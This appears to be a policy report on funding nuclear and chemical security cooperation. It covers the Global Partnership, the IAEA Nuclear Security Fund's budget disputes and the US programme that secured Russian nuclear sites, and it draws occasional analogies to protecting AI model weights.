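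Destroying chemical weapons fits the Partnership's aim well because it permanently removes shells that terrorists could steal and use. Dismantling submarines is harder to justify on those grounds, since nobody can carry off a submarine and radioactivity protects the spent fuel inside from theft. The more likely harm was a leak into the sea, which explains why Norway and Sweden, which are not G8 members, helped pay for the work and wanted to continue it after others had stopped. The Kananaskis guidelines did allow for this, listing nuclear safety, "including environmental" issues, alongside non-proliferation and counter-terrorism. Dismantling also moved some of the fuel from laid-up boats into proper storage.

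Of the four priorities, disposing of fissile material was the most directly relevant to preventing nuclear terrorism, but it had the fewest results. The G8's 2010 report lists only one item under this priority, a protocol the United States and Russia signed that April. Each country promised to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium, enough in total for 17,000 warheads.

Some smaller projects aimed directly at preventing theft. Nine donors paid for better guarding and accounting of nuclear material in Russia, and others helped Ukraine to do the same. Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the United States were paying to recover several hundred radioisotope generators that the Soviet Union had left at remote spots along its northern and eastern coasts. These devices make electricity from the heat of highly radioactive material, which someone could have used in a crude radiological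 bomb.

Heyes had led a 2011 evaluation which concluded that the Partnership had spent too much on projects in Russia of marginal relevance to the most urgent proliferation dangers. He still thought the submarine and chemical work impressive. The emphasis on this work had practical causes. Russia was a member as well as the recipient, and the projects followed its priorities. They were also few, large and easy to check, and the donors had already negotiated the legal arrangements for them. And Russia probably found it easier to let foreigners pay for scrapping old submarines than to let them into the buildings where it kept warheads and plutonium.

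### How donors find projects

Unlike the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, the Partnership has no common account to pay for projects. A senior official from a G8 country told Heyes that, strictly speaking, there are no Partnership projects. A government or international organisation runs each project and tells the other members about it, and the Partnership tries to match the project with members that can offer money or expertise. Officials compare their plans in a working group, looking for gaps and duplicate funding.

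The arrangement suited small donors to the work in Russia. New Zealand had pledged less than a million dollars and could hardly have run its own chemical weapons project, with separate lawyers, engineers and an agreement with Moscow, so it put its money into Shchuch'ye, which larger donors were already building. Heyes called this piggybacking a very successful feature of the Russian work, and expected it to matter more once projects spread around the world, because many members had no staff able to run one. Private donors could also contribute, and the list of contributors includes the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation.

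The Partnership cannot make a member pay for the most urgent project. Members decide by consensus, and each government chooses what to fund. Some officials who ran national programmes told Heyes that the Partnership had no influence on their own country's work, although they found it useful to know what the others were planning. One worried that the Partnership was "in danger of becoming just an advocacy group". A need can go unmet for as long as no donor cares about it, and this would apply equally to an AI developer in a poor country whose weights were badly protected. Somebody also has to describe the need first, which is awkward when the description is a list of security weaknesses.

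### After the first ten years

Before the 2007 summit at Heiligendamm in Germany, US officials pressed the other members to repeat the formula for a second decade after 2012, with another $10 billion from the United States and $10 billion from the rest, according to World Politics Review's *Future Global Nonproliferation Partnership Would Need More Follow-Through*. The leaders turned to other matters at the summit, but in 2008 they agreed that the Partnership should work worldwide and not only in Russia and Ukraine, which had become the second recipient in 2004.

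At Deauville in 2011, G8 leaders extended the Partnership indefinitely and focused it on nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological materials and expertise. Canada and the United States named sums for the next ten years. An official from one G8 country thought that others would find this difficult and that a fixed entry contribution might deter new members. Contributions could instead be voluntary and decided case by case, which made the Partnership easier to join but left no target for judging its second decade.

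In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the other seven leaders stopped meeting with it as the G8, and the Partnership has since been a G7 undertaking. Most members already considered the work in Russia nearly complete, so the break did far less damage than it would have done in 2004, when Germany and Italy were only starting. But the Partnership lost the country with most of the material it had been founded to secure.

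By 2013, 22 countries and the European Union had contributed to the Partnership, including Ukraine, which was also a recipient. The Partnership now has 31 members, according to The Trench's *Response is failure in the primary mission of preventing CBW*. Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership* describes a shift in its work towards biology. Biosecurity became a higher priority from 2014, and since 2021 members have added biological risk reduction in Africa, a renewed effort to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium, help for Ukraine against chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and work against disinformation.

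The members report their projects every year in an annex, but its totals are not a good guide to whether spending is rising, because they depend on whether the big donors file a report that year. In the Global Partnership's *GP Annex*, 10 members reported projects worth about $477 million for 2021, 25 reported about $2 billion for 2023, and 15 reported $3.13 billion for 2025, spread over 344 projects in 158 countries. The annexes also give the value of projects, which may differ from what the donors paid out that year. The totals for 2018 to 2025 add up to about $11.9 billion. Adding the $22 billion from the first decade gives about $34 billion, without counting the five years in between. The Mulroney Institute's *Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction* puts the total since 2002 at "over $25 billion".

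During Canada's presidency in 2025, the members looked at artificial intelligence and other new technologies. Wilton Park's *The good, the bad and the actionable* (2025) describes a workshop that June with weapons experts, technology companies and academics. The organisers wanted to know how AI, gene editing and 3D printing might make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and how the same tools might help prevent that. They noted that governments had developed few practical programmes on either question. Protecting the weights of an AI model would be a different kind of project, but it might qualify because the Kananaskis principles cover technology related to these weapons, and a member could argue that this includes a model able to help someone make a pathogen. That member could propose the project under the Partnership's informal rules and look for others to share the cost.

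In 2025 the Partnership also hired Chatham House, a British research institute, for what it calls the first independent evaluation of the Partnership as a multilateral mechanism. Canada and the United Kingdom, both members, paid for it. The evaluators reviewed 13 projects or groups of projects out of thousands and delivered their report in February 2026. According to the Partnership's published summary, they found that it had been decisive in reducing the risks it was set up to address, and that its absence would leave a dangerous gap. They also found that a few members provide most of the money and leadership while others are passive and sometimes miss meetings, that continuity between presidencies is weak, and that the Partnership is seen as a Western body. It also lacks a single compelling problem to unite its members, as the Soviet stockpile once did. The members have promised a joint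 response to the evaluators' 17 recommendations.

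## The IAEA Nuclear Security Fund

Unlike the Global Partnership, the Nuclear Security Fund is a common account. It pays for advice, training and equipment. The IAEA, which runs the fund, is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna with 180 member states, best known for its inspectors, who check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA has run occasional courses on guarding nuclear material since the 1970s, and it expanded this work after the Soviet Union collapsed and again after the attacks of September 2001.

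The fund spent only €33 million in 2024, about an eighth of CTR's budget for 2026. Donors had tied roughly nine-tenths of that year's contributions to particular activities. Member states disagree about whether the fund's work should depend on voluntary contributions. The obvious alternative is the budget that all members must pay into, but that budget nearly ran out of cash in 2026.

### Help only on request

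In the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), the agency's head repeats the rule that governs all the fund's work: responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State". The agency helps governments that ask but cannot force others to improve their security. Its inspectors have a legal right to visit nuclear sites, but they check whether the government is misusing the material, not whether the site is protected against theft.

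The rule has practical reasons. Few governments want to share a list of the weak points in a uranium store with 179 others, and officials would be less likely to invite foreign experts who could then give them orders. But it also means that help goes to the governments that ask for it, which may not be the ones with the worst-guarded material. Officials may not know how weak a site is, or may know and prefer to keep quiet. Even if a donor gave €10 million for new fences in a country that had not asked for them, the agency could not build them. A fund for AI model weights with the same rule could not help a developer whose government had not asked.

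States that join the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material must protect civilian nuclear material while it moves between countries, and an amendment that took effect in 2016 extends the duty to material used and stored at home. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025), the convention had 165 parties by December 2024, but the amendment had only 137. The agency runs workshops to persuade the others to join and helps governments write the laws they need. Between July 2024 and June 2025 it helped 13 countries, including Fiji, Uganda and Yemen. The convention has no inspectors of its own, so each state largely judges its own compliance.

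### From contribution to project

The agency's work follows a four-year Nuclear Security Plan. Staff draft each plan after consulting member states, and the agency's 35-member Board of Governors approves it. The Board approved the 2022–2025 plan in September 2021. The agency scheduled the 2026–2029 plan for the Board's September 2025 meeting and based it partly on needs that members had reported and on ideas from a May 2024 ministerial conference in Vienna. The plans do not oblige any member to pay for the work.

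The money comes through separate agreements with donors. Global Affairs Canada's *Protecting nuclear materials and facilities and deterring cyberattacks* describes one. Canada agreed to give the fund C$4.65 million between March 2026 and July 2028 for at least six meetings of a working group on the security of small reactors, a conference on transporting radioactive material, and a conference on computer security at nuclear sites. The agency could not use this money to meet a country's request for something else, such as new locks.

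Work in a country starts with a request from its government. The government and the IAEA can then agree on an Integrated Nuclear Security Sustainability Plan (INSSP), which lists what the country needs, in what order, and who will do the work. The plan has no legal force, and the agency keeps it confidential. A government can therefore describe its weaknesses to the IAEA without revealing them to every possible donor, which solves a problem the Global Partnership left open. Donors then have to rely on the agency's summary of the need, which may be one reason they prefer to pay for conferences.

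A government can also invite a mission from the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). A team of experts from other countries studies the host's laws and regulations, visits sites, and compares what it finds with the convention and IAEA guidance. The team then gives the government a confidential report with nonbinding recommendations. Officials often use the findings to write or update the INSSP.

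The IPPAS programme began in 1995, and the mission to Romania in December 2024 was its 108th, so the agency has averaged fewer than four a year. It ran six in 2024, in Romania, the United States, Japan, the Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Zimbabwe. Preparation takes months. Rwanda held a national workshop in January and received its mission in October. Because rich countries with large nuclear industries also invite missions, a poorer country can ask for one without seeming to admit that its security is unusually bad.

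The help that follows can be a workshop, a course at the agency's training centre in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, a loan of equipment, or better physical protection at a site. Some of it has little to do with nuclear plants, such as the security help the agency has given 48 countries at 78 major public events over 20 years. In 2024 the fund's spending rose fastest on written guidance, where it more than doubled, and on education and training, where it grew by over 60 percent.

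Nobody outside the agency can say how much all this has reduced the risk of theft. The IAEA counts missions, courses and publications. The confidentiality that persuades governments to invite experts also stops outsiders from checking whether those governments acted on the advice. The agency is piloting knowledge tests and follow-up surveys for trainees, but these measure what trainees learned, not whether a storage site is harder to rob. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), delivered to the Board that March, asked for a more analytical account of global trends and of how they would change the agency's programme.

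### How much money, and whose

The table below gives the fund's finances in millions of euros. An allotment is money the IAEA has set aside for a project. The agency prefers allotments to revenue as a measure, because under its accounting rules a contribution sometimes counts as revenue only after the work is finished. For 2020 to 2023 the agency gives spending as a percentage of allotments, so the spending figures for those years are approximate.

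| Year | Allotted to projects | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28 | – |
| 2020 | 94 | 15 |
| 2021 | 23 | 25 |
| 2022 | 20 | 27 |
| 2023 | 48 | 32 |
| 2024 | 28 | 33 |

The largest yearly allotment was nearly five times the smallest, but spending rose every year after 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most meetings and travel. The agency managed this by carrying money over from year to year. At the end of 2024 it held €67 million in reserve, about two years' spending.

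Neither column exactly matches the fund's yearly income. The IAEA reports that €3.9 million of the 2024 contributions, or 9 percent, was not earmarked for a specific activity, which implies total contributions of about €43 million that year. The same calculation gives about €25 million for 2023. These totals differ a lot from each year's allotments, but over the two years contributions come to about €68 million and allotments to €76 million, so much of the yearly difference is probably due to timing.

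Allotments for all six years total €241 million, or about $270 million at the exchange rates of the time. CTR has $282.8 million for fiscal year 2026 alone, but most of its recent money has gone to biological work, so the gap in nuclear security alone would be smaller. The fund's activities are also cheaper than CTR's plants and dismantling work, because the fund mostly pays for people to meet, travel and teach.

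Since 2002, 48 states, a little over a quarter of the IAEA's members, have contributed to the fund. The IAEA's *Contributions* page lists 25 states and the European Union as government donors for 2020 to 2024. The states include China, Pakistan, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. Russia gave money as recently as 2023, nine years after it ended nearly all nuclear security cooperation with the United States.

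The agency's list of donors gives only the range of contributions, from a few thousand euros to more than €11 million, and not the amount from each donor. The EU says it has given nearly €67 million since 2003, or about €3 million a year. The United States has long been a major source of voluntary funding for the IAEA as a whole. Some donors give goods or services instead of cash. In 2024, nearly half of the agency's nuclear security events had more than one funder.

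### Why money sits idle while projects wait

The fund had €67 million in reserve, but the agency could not spend it on whatever members most needed because donors had attached conditions to it. As a result, in January 2025 it had a list of projects that it had offered to donors but could not start.

Suppose, for example, that three donors each give €1 million earmarked for training, but the agency can usefully run only €2 million worth of courses that year. A country also asks for €500,000 of alarms. The fund has €1 million it cannot spend, and the alarms have no funding. A fourth donor might pay for them, or one of the three might agree to change its terms, but either would take months of negotiation. Money without earmarks avoids this problem. The agency received almost twice as much of it in 2024 as in 2023, though the 2023 amount was very small.

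Donors understandably earmark their payments, because officials who have to explain a payment to their parliament can point more easily to a conference or a course than to a share of a general programme. Canada's payment came from a budget for reducing the threat from weapons, and the record lists expected results for each activity. But conditions that suit each donor leave the agency with a poor set of projects overall. In March 2026 the EU complained of a "significant funding shortfall" in some parts of the programme and asked other donors to give more. The EU's own latest allocation of €7.2 million covers training and similar support around the world, help for Ukraine, and a fellowship programme.

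### The dispute over the regular budget

The IAEA's main income is its regular budget, to which every member owes a share based largely on national income. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets this budget at €442.1 million for 2026. Nuclear verification, which includes inspections, gets €171.4 million. Nuclear safety and nuclear security together get €42.8 million.

Nuclear security is one of at least five programmes that share the €42.8 million. An equal split among five would give it €8.6 million, about a quarter of what the fund spent in 2024, and it probably receives less. A resolution introduced in the US House of Representatives in April 2026 describes the agency's nuclear security office as relying "almost exclusively" on voluntary funding.

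Donors who want to move the work into the regular budget argue that this would make the money predictable. A security plan lasts four years, and a country that has just installed alarms may need help with them for longer, but a voluntary donor can stop at any time. Compulsory dues would also stop governments from leaving the bill to others, since the 132 members that have never given to the fund would have to contribute something.

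Many developing states oppose the move. They value the IAEA mainly for its help with cancer treatment, farming and water, which the agency calls technical cooperation, and most of them have no uranium or plutonium that could be used in a bomb. They fear, among other things, that nuclear security would take money from that help.

This fear is well founded as long as the budget stays frozen. The staff proposed a 2026 and 2027 budget that would keep up with inflation, but the members held it at the 2025 level in cash terms, €51 million less than proposed over the two years. If the agency moved €33 million of security work into that budget, it would have to cut the same amount elsewhere, which is more than the €31.1 million it spends on managing technical cooperation. The technical cooperation projects have a separate, mostly voluntary source of money, so they would not lose funds directly, but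 they would suffer if fewer staff were left to run them.

Members could avoid the cuts by raising the regular budget by the same €33 million, or about 7.5 percent. The wealthy contributors who would pay most of it have generally resisted increases. John Tilemann, who was chief of staff to two heads of the IAEA, and John Carlson describe how this resistance developed in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. From the 1980s the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of mainly Western contributors, pressed UN organisations to limit budget growth to inflation, and later to stop it altogether. When these governments thought a programme was vital, they paid for it separately.

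That arrangement gives a rich donor the security work it wants, and a say in the details, without higher dues to fund the agency's other work. Tilemann and Carlson warn that it also gives donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. Donors ask for predictable funding but mostly don't make the longer pledges without earmarks that would provide it, which suggests that they value control more.

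The other fear is that security could become a condition for technical cooperation. A country that wanted a cobalt machine to treat cancer might first have to satisfy the IAEA that it could guard one. Some check is reasonable, because the radioactive source inside the machine could be used in a crude radiological weapon. But a government that badly needed the machine could hardly refuse other demands, and the rule that help comes only on request would then mean little. Moving the funding would not by itself create such a condition. Members would have to decide on it separately, which they could do even while the work was still voluntary.

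### Late payments in 2025 and 2026

The case for the regular budget depends on members paying their dues on time, and lately many have paid late. In September 2023 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Board that he did not know whether he could pay salaries in a month, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Members then paid, and the agency had enough cash throughout 2024.

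The problem returned in June 2026, when Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reports that more than half of the members had not paid that year's dues, including some of the largest contributors. The agency was still running when its members met in September, but the crisis continued.

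Tilemann and Carlson blame the United States and China, which together owe 45 percent of the budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind, so a government can pay many months late without formal penalty. Some of the American delay is routine, because the State Department has paid part of its dues to international organisations a year late since the 1980s. The IAEA can plan for that yearly delay much more easily than for one whose length depends on politics.

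It is less clear how far Washington has deliberately held back money from the IAEA. In January 2025 the Trump administration suspended two programmes that supported the agency's inspectors, and by March it had restored one, according to The New York Times' *Trump Freeze on Aid to Nuclear Inspectors Undercuts His Iran Policy*. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed ending voluntary contributions to a wide range of UN agencies, but CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* notes that the State Department specifically said it intended to fund the IAEA.

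On 20 October 2026, Stricker wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) that two leading non-proliferation agencies, presumably the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), were in difficulty even though the State Department had described them as serving American security. A week earlier, the *Washington Post* had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had paid only about 20 percent of its 2026 OPCW dues, according to *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. The State Department replied that it supported the organisation's mission and was continually assessing how well it managed American taxpayers' money.

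*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that by late November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mostly because of US arrears, and might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. This shows what can happen when one country owes a large share of an organisation's compulsory budget. For the IAEA, there is evidence only that the largest contributors were paying late.

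Nuclear security work is partly shielded from these shortages because much of it is funded by voluntary contributions that donors have already paid. The reserve could keep courses and missions going for a while, as long as the agency can still pay the staff and run the buildings this work depends on. But a government that withholds its dues can just as easily stop its voluntary contributions, which it can do without risking its vote.

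Some American legislators have asked for steadier funding. On 23 April 2026 Representative Bill Foster and ten other Democrats introduced House Resolution 1210, which calls the voluntary funding "inherently unpredictable and inconsistent". It encourages the United States and other members to give the Nuclear Security Fund appropriate political, technical and financial support and to supply reliable resources for the Nuclear Security Plan. The resolution went to the Committee on Foreign Affairs. If adopted, it would express the House's opinion but provide no money.

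The sponsors also want a strategy to attract private contributions. The fund had 16 non-governmental donors in 2024, but until recently most contributions from such donors were connected with renting exhibition space at the agency's conferences. The agency has since persuaded some to pledge specialised equipment for the training centre.

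## Installing security equipment and keeping it working after the funding ends

The US Energy Department's MPC&A programme spent more than $1 billion in Russia, where it installed doors, alarms, cameras and computers at dozens of sites. Much of the equipment worked well when it was new. Running and repairing a security system for 20 years can cost more than buying it, and the department was still handing those costs over to Russia when Russia ended the cooperation in December 2014. Hardly anyone outside Russia knows what condition the equipment is in today.

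### One site, from survey to handover

The Institute of Physics and Power Engineering in Obninsk held several tonnes of nuclear material, and its staff had no exact count of their fuel disks. The US Department of Energy took sites like this one through a survey, quick fixes, a full upgrade and then a handover.

A team from the US national laboratories, which also design nuclear weapons, surveyed the site with its staff. They worked out what material each building held, how easily someone could make a weapon from it, and how a thief might reach it. The department's 1998 design guidelines were less strict than American standards. They aimed to stop one employee or a small group of criminals, not terrorists with explosives, so that the budget could cover more material. They also called for barriers close to the material, around vaults and workrooms, where a thief could not easily get round them.

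Once both sides agreed on a design, the American laboratory signed a contract with the Russian site, which did the work itself or hired a subcontractor. GAO reported in 2000 that the laboratories generally paid only after receiving and accepting the work.

The quick fixes took 6 to 12 months. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and put seals on containers. Sites began requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled material. At Obninsk, the team bricked up windows in several buildings and installed vault doors and access controls. These measures were simple to maintain, but they protected better against burglars than against dishonest employees.

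The full upgrade usually took another 18 to 24 months and completed three overlapping systems. Physical protection depends on guards arriving before a thief can escape. If a thief needs 8 minutes to escape after setting off an alarm and the guards need 12 minutes to arrive, the alarm is nearly useless, however good the sensor is. The site can slow the thief down or bring the guards closer. At the Mayak complex, the programme laid interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held 15 tonnes of plutonium in more than 5,000 containers. Elsewhere it helped sites move their guard posts.

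Material control covers people who are authorized to enter. Badges limit which rooms they can enter, seals show whether someone has opened a container, and radiation monitors at the exits check people and vehicles as they leave. Material accounting records what should be there. Staff measure the material, put bar codes on the containers, and enter the measurements and codes in a database so that they can detect a missing item at the next count. At Obninsk, the team found a faster way to take inventory and encouraged the institute to keep rarely used material in sealed containers.

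To prepare for the handover, the department paid for warranties, spare parts, training and written procedures, at first for up to three years after installation. It could give guards helmets, radios and winter uniforms, but not weapons, ammunition or salaries. Alarms are of little use without guards, yet the site had to fund its guards throughout.

How the handover went at Obninsk is not public. Rosatom, the agency that took over from Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, refused to let GAO visit the institute for its 2007 report, and the Energy Department has classified the locations of its projects.

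### How the programme counted its progress

The department counted the buildings it had protected and the tonnes of material inside them. The table shows the totals in three GAO reports.

| Year of report and area | Buildings needing work | Buildings reported as done | Material in those buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, Russia and seven other former Soviet states | 332 | 113 (34%) | about 50 of 650 tonnes (7%) |
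| 2001, Russia only | 252 | 115 (46%), of which 34 had only quick fixes | 192 of 603 tonnes (32%) |
| 2007, Russia and nine other countries | 210 | 175 (83%), of which 51 were unfinished | about 300 of 600 tonnes (50%) |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 2000 list included 126 buildings that held no weapon-usable material but supported those that did. The 2001 total included 106 tonnes in buildings that had received only quick fixes, whereas the 2000 total counted only buildings with an installed system.

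The department's reported progress depended heavily on what it measured. Until February 2006 it reported the share of material it had secured, and then it switched to the share of buildings. By the end of that fiscal year it could report 83 percent of its buildings as secured, although they held only about half of the material. Buildings that were easy to reach tended to hold little material. In 2000, GAO found that civilian sites had 5 percent of the material and most of the finished buildings, while Russia's nuclear weapons complex had more than 90 percent of the material and 11 finished buildings out of 171.

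Totals measured in tonnes can also mislead. A laboratory with 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium adds almost nothing to a total of 600 tonnes, but it has enough for a bomb. The department had started with the small civilian sites partly for that reason. It also chose them because they were in more open places around Moscow and St Petersburg, and because thieves had already taken material from one of them, the Luch plant at Podolsk.

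The department also called buildings "secured" too early. GAO found in 2007 that the department used the label as soon as the quick fixes were in place. In 51 buildings, all in the weapons complex, the full upgrade was still under way, so they lacked most of the protection against theft by employees, which the department considered the greatest threat. The department agreed that the measure was confusing and said it would change it, but its budget request to Congress that February used the old one.

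### Buildings the Americans could not enter

The total of 210 covered only buildings where the department planned to work. It left out two plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads, so the programme could have finished its list without improving security at either. The department believed the two plants held hundreds of tonnes of material.

A 1993 Russian law made the design and security arrangements of weapons sites a state secret. The ministry accepted equipment for these sites but often would not let Americans see where it went. In February 2001 American teams could not enter 104 of the 252 buildings on the Russian list, including 93 of the 127 in the weapons complex, according to GAO. At Sarov, Russia's main weapons design laboratory, the American team gave the staff components to install and could not tell afterwards which buildings had received them. In September 1999 the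 department suspended new work at Sarov and five other weapons sites.

The Russian Navy was more welcoming, partly because past incidents had persuaded it that theft was a real danger. In 1993, for example, two sailors stole 4.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Sevmorput shipyard in Murmansk, though the authorities later recovered it. The department sent the same four people to every project, and the navy let them in. By the end of fiscal year 2006 the programme had finished work on all 21 buildings on its list for naval fuel.

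At other sensitive sites, the two sides found substitutes for visits, such as remote video monitoring. In 2005 they agreed on a plan for 20 sites, and the department gained access to almost all of the buildings it covered. They never agreed on the two warhead plants. In November 2004 the department let senior Russian officials visit Pantex, the equivalent American plant in Texas, but Rosatom did not invite American officials in return. Rosatom also turned down help that required no access at all, so secrecy about the buildings may not have been its only objection.

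### Why upkeep can cost more than the equipment

In 1998 the department finished a security system at one Russian site without a specific plan to maintain it. Russia kept American officials out from 1999, and when they returned in September 2002 they found the equipment in severe disrepair. Fixing it cost about $800,000.

A simple calculation shows how large the cost of upkeep can be. Suppose the equipment costs $10 million and upkeep takes 15 percent of that, or $1.5 million, every year for 20 years. The payments add up to $30 million. Money due later costs less today, because a donor can set aside a smaller sum now and let it earn interest. At 3 percent a year, the present value of the upkeep is

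1.5 million × (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.03 = 1.5 million × 14.88 ≈ 22.3 million dollars.

The whole system therefore costs $32.3 million, and a donor who buys only the equipment pays less than a third of it.

| What the donor pays for | Donor pays (millions of dollars) | Site pays (millions of dollars) | Donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment only | 10.0 | 22.3 | 31% |
| Equipment and 3 years of upkeep | 14.2 | 18.1 | 44% |
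| Equipment and 10 years of upkeep | 22.8 | 9.5 | 71% |
| Equipment and all 20 years of upkeep | 32.3 | 0 | 100% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed upkeep rate of 15 percent a year. Upkeep costs more than the equipment at any rate above about 6.7 percent. At 5 percent it comes to only $7.4 million, but if the site also has to replace everything after ten years, that adds another $7.4 million. By 2014 some of the cameras and monitors from the programme's early years were already out of date. Computer equipment for protecting model weights would probably have a high upkeep rate as well, because its software needs constant updates.

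The department also expected upkeep to be expensive. In 2001 it estimated that it would spend $823 million to finish installing equipment in Russia and $712 million to support that equipment until 2020. By 2007 it expected the remaining installation work to cost $98 million and planned to spend $437.8 million on upkeep by 2013, or about $63 million a year. These sums covered only the American share.

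The calculation also leaves out the cost of the donor's staff. The national laboratories spent $449 million on the programme between fiscal years 1996 and 1999, and 57 percent of it stayed in the United States, mostly as pay. Equipment for the sites cost $81.5 million, or 18 percent of the total.

Lack of money is one reason a site may neglect upkeep. Officials at three of the four Russian institutes that GAO visited for its 2007 report doubted that their institutes could afford upkeep once American funding ended. Rosatom's deputy head, however, had said in September 2006 that Russia no longer needed American help.

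A site with enough money may neglect upkeep for the same reason that owners buy too little equipment. In the earlier example, a theft does $1 billion of harm, $100 million of it to the owner. If the security system lowers the chance of a theft by a quarter of a percentage point each year, keeping it working is worth $2.5 million a year to all countries together but only $250,000 to the owner. If upkeep costs $1.5 million a year, an owner that counted only its own losses would let the system decay. A donor who pays for equipment because the owner would buy too little should expect the same problem with upkeep every year afterwards.

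Russian law required certification of equipment at nuclear sites, which made upkeep harder because the government might refuse to pay for maintaining uncertified equipment. The department regarded certification as Russia's job but paid for some of it. In 2007 eight sites still had uncertified instruments for measuring nuclear material. Project teams had begun to choose Russian-made equipment because sites could find parts and technicians for it nearby.

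### Seven signs that a site can manage alone

In this programme, sustainability meant a site's ability to run, repair and replace its security systems after the donor stopped paying. The department divided it into seven elements, which GAO listed in 2020. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Element | What the site should have | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A security staff with clear duties and its own plans | Everyone assumes that someone else checks the alarms |
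| Documentation | Written procedures that follow Russian rules | Each shift does the job differently |
| Training | A training plan with money behind it | The only person who understands the database retires |
| Cost analysis | Estimates of running and replacement costs | The cameras all fail in a year with no budget for new ones |
| Maintenance | An equipment list, spare parts and regular calibration | A monitor drifts until it misses uranium |
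| Performance testing | Regular checks that find and correct faults | Nobody notices that an alarm is dead |
| Configuration management | A review of every change to the system | Builders add a door and nobody adds a sensor |

Project teams rated each of the 25 Russian sites from low to high on each of the seven elements, for up to 175 ratings. GAO compared the ratings it had reported in 2010 with the latest ones, mostly from 2012 to 2014, and found about 50% more high ratings and about half as many low ones. The organisation element improved most and had the most high ratings.

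The public version of the report does not give the numbers behind these changes, so it is hard to tell how good the sites had become. For example, if there had been 40 high and 60 low ratings in 2010, there would be about 60 high and 30 low ratings by 2014, which would still leave 30 weaknesses. GAO did report that low scores persisted at many sites. The teams were also rating work they had helped to do. The department had changed some of the definitions in 2013, though officials thought the old and new definitions were similar enough to compare.

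After the cooperation ended, the teams wrote a final summary for each site. Six concerns came up most often and made up about 70 percent of the total:

- how quickly guards would respond
- whether sites tested their systems
- money for upkeep
- physical protection
- security culture, meaning how seriously staff took the rules
- access and cooperation

### The handover stopped three years early

In 2002 Congress told the department to build a security system that Russia would be funding on its own by 1 January 2013. In 2010 GAO found that sites had made only limited progress on the seven elements and suggested that Congress consider extending the deadline. Congress moved it to 1 January 2018, but Russia ended the cooperation three years before that date.

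The department had finished much of the work by then, but it could not say exactly how much. Team members estimated that the work was 90 percent complete at one site and less complete at others, and GAO could not calculate a total because the records were incomplete. One site still had several kilometres of new fence, guard towers and sensors to finish. At another, the two sides had agreed on a $1 million project to move the guards closer and a $300,000 software update for the alarm station. The department had set the money aside, but Russia ended the cooperation before signing.

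Work on national rules had gone further. The department reported that it had completed or mostly completed at least 10 of 11 such projects, including ones on inspector training and the security of material in transit. Some contact with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator continued after 2014, including technical support on 11 regulations. Little is known about whether sites obey the regulations, and GAO's interviewees thought the fines for violations were negligible.

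Few Americans have visited the sites since 2014, and the last direct assessments were made in that year or earlier. Starting in fiscal year 2015, Congress largely barred the department from paying for new work in Russia. GAO asked to interview Russian officials for its 2020 report, but Russia refused.

GAO therefore relied on people who had worked in the programme or studied Russian nuclear security. They disagreed about whether Russia had replaced the American money. One said sites with their own income, for example from selling medical isotopes, could pay for security more easily. The outside experts thought sites had probably kept up their defences against intruders but were neglecting protection against theft by employees. One noted that the security services had tightened control of the closed cities, which might help for a while but could make managers complacent about inventories.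 The tighter control would also partly revive the Soviet practice of monitoring people more carefully than uranium.

### Research reactors and Ukraine

Securing research reactors in other countries was a smaller and cheaper job. Some of these reactors run on highly enriched uranium. By August 2009 the Energy Department had upgraded security at 18 of the 22 reactors in one of its programmes for about $8 million, or about $440,000 each. Governments sometimes shared the cost, and the Czech Republic paid $800,000 towards one reactor.

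GAO visited five of the reactors, in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Romania and Serbia, and found weaknesses at four. Most were procedural. Guards at two reactors had never practised with the outside police who were supposed to help them. Staff at one did not search visitors, and another had no background checks. One reactor's uranium storage pool had heavy protective covers that only a crane could move, but the staff were not using them. The programme had bought alarms, doors and cameras but had done little about how people used them.

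At one of the reactors, the department had spent $760,000 on equipment, planned another $650,000 of upgrades, and set aside $378,000 for maintenance over "the next several years". If that means five years, annual maintenance comes to about 5 percent of the cost of the equipment and upgrades, well under the 15 percent assumed above. But the maintenance money was only the American contribution, and the operator also had to pay its own staff.

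The department bought maintenance contracts for some reactors on condition that the country or operator promised in writing to pay for maintenance afterwards. The promise did not have to last forever, because the department expected to protect the reactors only until someone could remove the uranium or convert the reactors to other fuel, whereas a Russian weapons plant needs protection indefinitely.

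The money came much faster in Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Congress gave the Energy Department $161.3 million for nuclear security and safety there. GAO's *Ukraine* (2025) reports that $110.3 million of it went to the office for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, which trained emergency teams, set up remote radiation sensors and bought powerful computers for American laboratories. The programme that protects sites and looks for smuggled material received $49 million.

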